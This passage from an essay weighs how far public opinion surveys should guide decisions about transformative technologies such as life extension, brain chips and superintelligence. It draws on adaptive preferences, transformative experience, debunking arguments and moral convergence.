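Majority opposition raised the estimated chance that the technology is bad only from 50% to 60%, because opposition was likely whether the technology was good or bad. Majority support would have been stronger evidence. It had a 40% chance of occurring if the technology was good and a 10% chance if it was bad, so it would have raised the estimated chance that the technology is good from 50% to 80%.

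The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. Someone who thinks the public would oppose a good technology only 10% of the time should move from 50% to 90% confidence that a technology is bad when the public opposes it. Much of the disagreement about how seriously to take public opposition is therefore about how often people have rejected things that turned out well. Historical cases could help settle this, but only if people's later approval is a fair test of whether something turned out well.

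### Wanting what seems possible

In a fable retold by La Fontaine, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are too sour to eat. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the story against the utilitarian idea that societies should satisfy people's wants. If someone keeps the fox away from the grapes, a utilitarian has to say the fox loses nothing, since he doesn't want them. But the only reason he doesn't want them is that he believes he can't have them. Elster calls wants formed this way adaptive preferences.

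The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are more concerned with injustice. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns quotes Sen's remark that people who are hungry and ill can rate their lives highly if they have learned to "take pleasure in small mercies". Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some preferences are a bad basis for policy. Her list of central human capabilities, the things every person should be able to do and be, includes some that many women have not wanted. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, distinguishes these objections from Elster's objection that people don't form such preferences autonomously.

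Hornsey and colleagues' participants wanted to live longer when they could imagine a pill for eternal youth. This may be because some people limit their wishes to what they think possible, but the pill also made the extra years more attractive.

It is hard to prove that a preference is adaptive in a way that should count against it. Robeyns gives the philosopher Serene Khader's definition, under which such a preference conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and probably would not have formed in better ones. Applying this to people who are content to die at 90 means first deciding whether basic flourishing requires a longer life, which is the question in dispute. Khader also warns that observers may overlook a sensible trade-off or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture.

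*In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that whether one is rational depends on how the person appraises it. Someone who has thought about death for years and accepts it at 90 may endorse that attitude, unlike the fox in the fable, who fools himself into thinking the grapes he can't reach are sour. Nussbaum partly avoids paternalism by aiming to give people the capability to do something while leaving them free not to do it. Applied to longer lives, her approach would support making life-extending treatments available without expecting anyone to want them.

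Adaptation also weakens the claim that people will be glad of a technology once they have it. The preface to Elster's book points out that if people's desires adjusted completely to their circumstances, whatever anyone did would satisfy them, so their satisfaction would be no guide to what to do. If people in 2080 are happy with their brain chips, they may have discovered that the chips are good or stopped wanting a life they can no longer have.

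### Choices that change the person choosing

In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines Dracula offering the reader a single chance to become a vampire. His minions, who are already vampires, say the choice is easy. They know what being a vampire is like, but becoming vampires has changed them, and the reader may not trust what they now care about. If they remember being human, they also qualify as Mill's judges, so his test is least reliable for the changes that alter people most.

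Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something they couldn't have learned without it. Her example, cited in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is tasting durian, a fruit whose flavour no description can convey. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what someone cares about or who they are. Falling in love can be both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, and mind uploading or a brain chip might be too.

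People can't work out how much they would value a transformative experience they have never had, so neither a "yes" nor a "no" to a pollster is well informed. Sebo and Paul (2019) add, in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, that if people can foresee that a choice will change their preferences, it is unclear whether they should decide by their present preferences alone.

Villiger reviews the many replies philosophers have offered. One is that people can rely on evidence of how others fared. If 90% of people similar to a patient were glad of an implant five years later, the patient has some reason to expect the same, though the worry about adaptation still applies. This works for changes that a few people can try first, but it is little help with superintelligence, which would affect everyone at about the same time.

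Paul's problem also doesn't apply to many survey answers. For example, people don't need to know how a brain chip feels to worry that only the rich could afford one.

### Explaining an intuition away

A debunking argument explains why people hold a belief without assuming that it is true. If they would have held the belief whether or not it was true, their holding it is no evidence for it. For example, several of Caviola and colleagues' participants mentioned crowding when they chose between a smaller and a larger happy civilisation, although the question had excluded it. If everyone who preferred the smaller one had answered for that reason, we could learn something from their preference about life on a crowded planet, but not about whether more happy people are better. Similar arguments can be made from findings on disgust and attachment to the status quo, and the reversal test is one way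 to look for them.

A successful debunking argument removes a reason for a belief but doesn't show that the opposite is true. Explaining where a belief came from also isn't enough to debunk it. Evolution explains why people think pain is bad, but few people conclude from this that it isn't. The debunker has to show that the process that produced the belief misleads people on the question at hand, as their experience of crowding does when a survey question specifies that there will be no crowding.

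The same tests apply to the judgments of philosophers and technologists. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which moral dilemmas were presented influenced professional philosophers' judgments at least as much as other people's. Technologists' judgments may also reflect financial interests and self-selection. In Schubert and colleagues' study, people committed to preventing extinction were far more likely than the public to find it uniquely bad. This may be because they had thought harder about it or because they had read the same few books. If the errors in a hundred such people's judgments had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, averaging those judgments would be about as accurate as averaging three independent ones.

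So debunking the public's intuitions does not justify replacing them with one's own. Experts' views deserve more weight where they know more facts, such as how a treatment works or how likely a disaster is. It is less clear that experts are better at judging how good a life of 500 years would be.

### Present agreement and people who can't answer

In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that even near-universal agreement today is weak evidence that people would eventually settle on an accurate view of what is good and act on it.

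People with different values all want health, wealth and freedom, because these are useful for almost any goal. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants can both support a cure for cancer. Once technology has provided such things, the first might favour constant bliss with hardly any desires left, which the second would consider a poor life. On this view, the popularity of curing diseases among Americans' hopes for AI shows what they would like first, but not what they would want after that.

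Social pressure also produces agreement. In 1890, under pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done little moral reflection so far, and compare people to walkers who set out from one spot in different directions. The walkers are still close together after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

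How important this is depends on another claim in the series, that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If many quite different futures would be excellent, agreement on health, freedom and safety could cover most of what matters.

In a summary of the essay, MacAskill writes that people will have to try hard to work out what is best, "even if initially counterintuitive or strange". Anyone who expects the best futures to look strange should also expect the public to dislike them. In the Bayesian example, if the chance that people would oppose a good technology is raised from 0.6 to 0.85, their opposition moves even odds only to 51%. The same reasoning makes it easy to dismiss any objection, so people who use it need some other way to find out when they are wrong.

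Surveys also leave out many of those a decision will affect. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that much past moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can't do that, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Future people can't complain about a decision made before they are born, and people who never exist can't complain at all. Companies could design digital minds never to object to servitude, and even to enjoy it. This would be an extreme case of Elster's problem. Asking such minds whether they were content would tell us little, because the company would have chosen their desires as well as their conditions.

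Philosophers haven't consulted these parties either, so the parties' absence from the surveys is no reason to prefer a philosopher's judgment to the public's. But it does mean that public approval can't settle the questions on which the absent parties have the most at stake.

### Four ways to use the answers

| Position | What it means if most people oppose a technology | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
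| Follow present preferences | Society should not adopt it | The answers change with the wording |
| Follow informed or idealised preferences | Someone should find out whether they would still object after learning and reflecting | People can reflect in different ways and reach different answers |
| Use preferences as one input to moral reasoning | Their objection is a judgment to weigh against others | No rule fixes the weight |
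| Treat preferences as limits on legitimate action | No one may impose it on them, even if it would be good | The limits leave open what to aim for |

Following people's present preferences is most reasonable for choices about their own lives, where all three reasons apply. It is least reasonable where many survey answers are nonattitudes, because the people who gave them may have no preference to follow.

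A deliberative poll goes a short way towards informed preferences. Philosophers who appeal to idealised preferences mean what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such a procedure has "free parameters", choices that the facts can't settle. For example, people might differ on whether to give up an intuition for a simpler theory. People may also refuse to act on what their idealised selves would conclude. After countless years of ethical reflection, you might decide that your partner's interests deserve no special importance, but you would probably still buy them a birthday present.

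The third position fits what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree. Survey results can show which judgments are widespread. For instance, Caviola and colleagues' participants thought on average that adding a happy person improves the world, so a philosopher who disagrees can't simply appeal to common sense. Surveys also expose conflicts between judgments. The same researchers found people who said that adding unhappy people is bad but preferred the larger of two miserable civilisations, and who would have to give up one of these views. However, people making these adjustments may keep the findings they like and debunk the rest.

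The fourth position relies on people's right to a say, so correlated errors don't weaken it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Estlund grants that some people may judge better than others but rejects letting them decide for everyone. He argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, and that those left out could rightly object to being ruled by others. A company that expected the public to be grateful for superintelligence later would face this objection even if it were right.

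People can use their say in a decision to harm others. If a majority approved of creating digital minds for unpaid labour, their right to take part in the decision would not make the minds' treatment acceptable.
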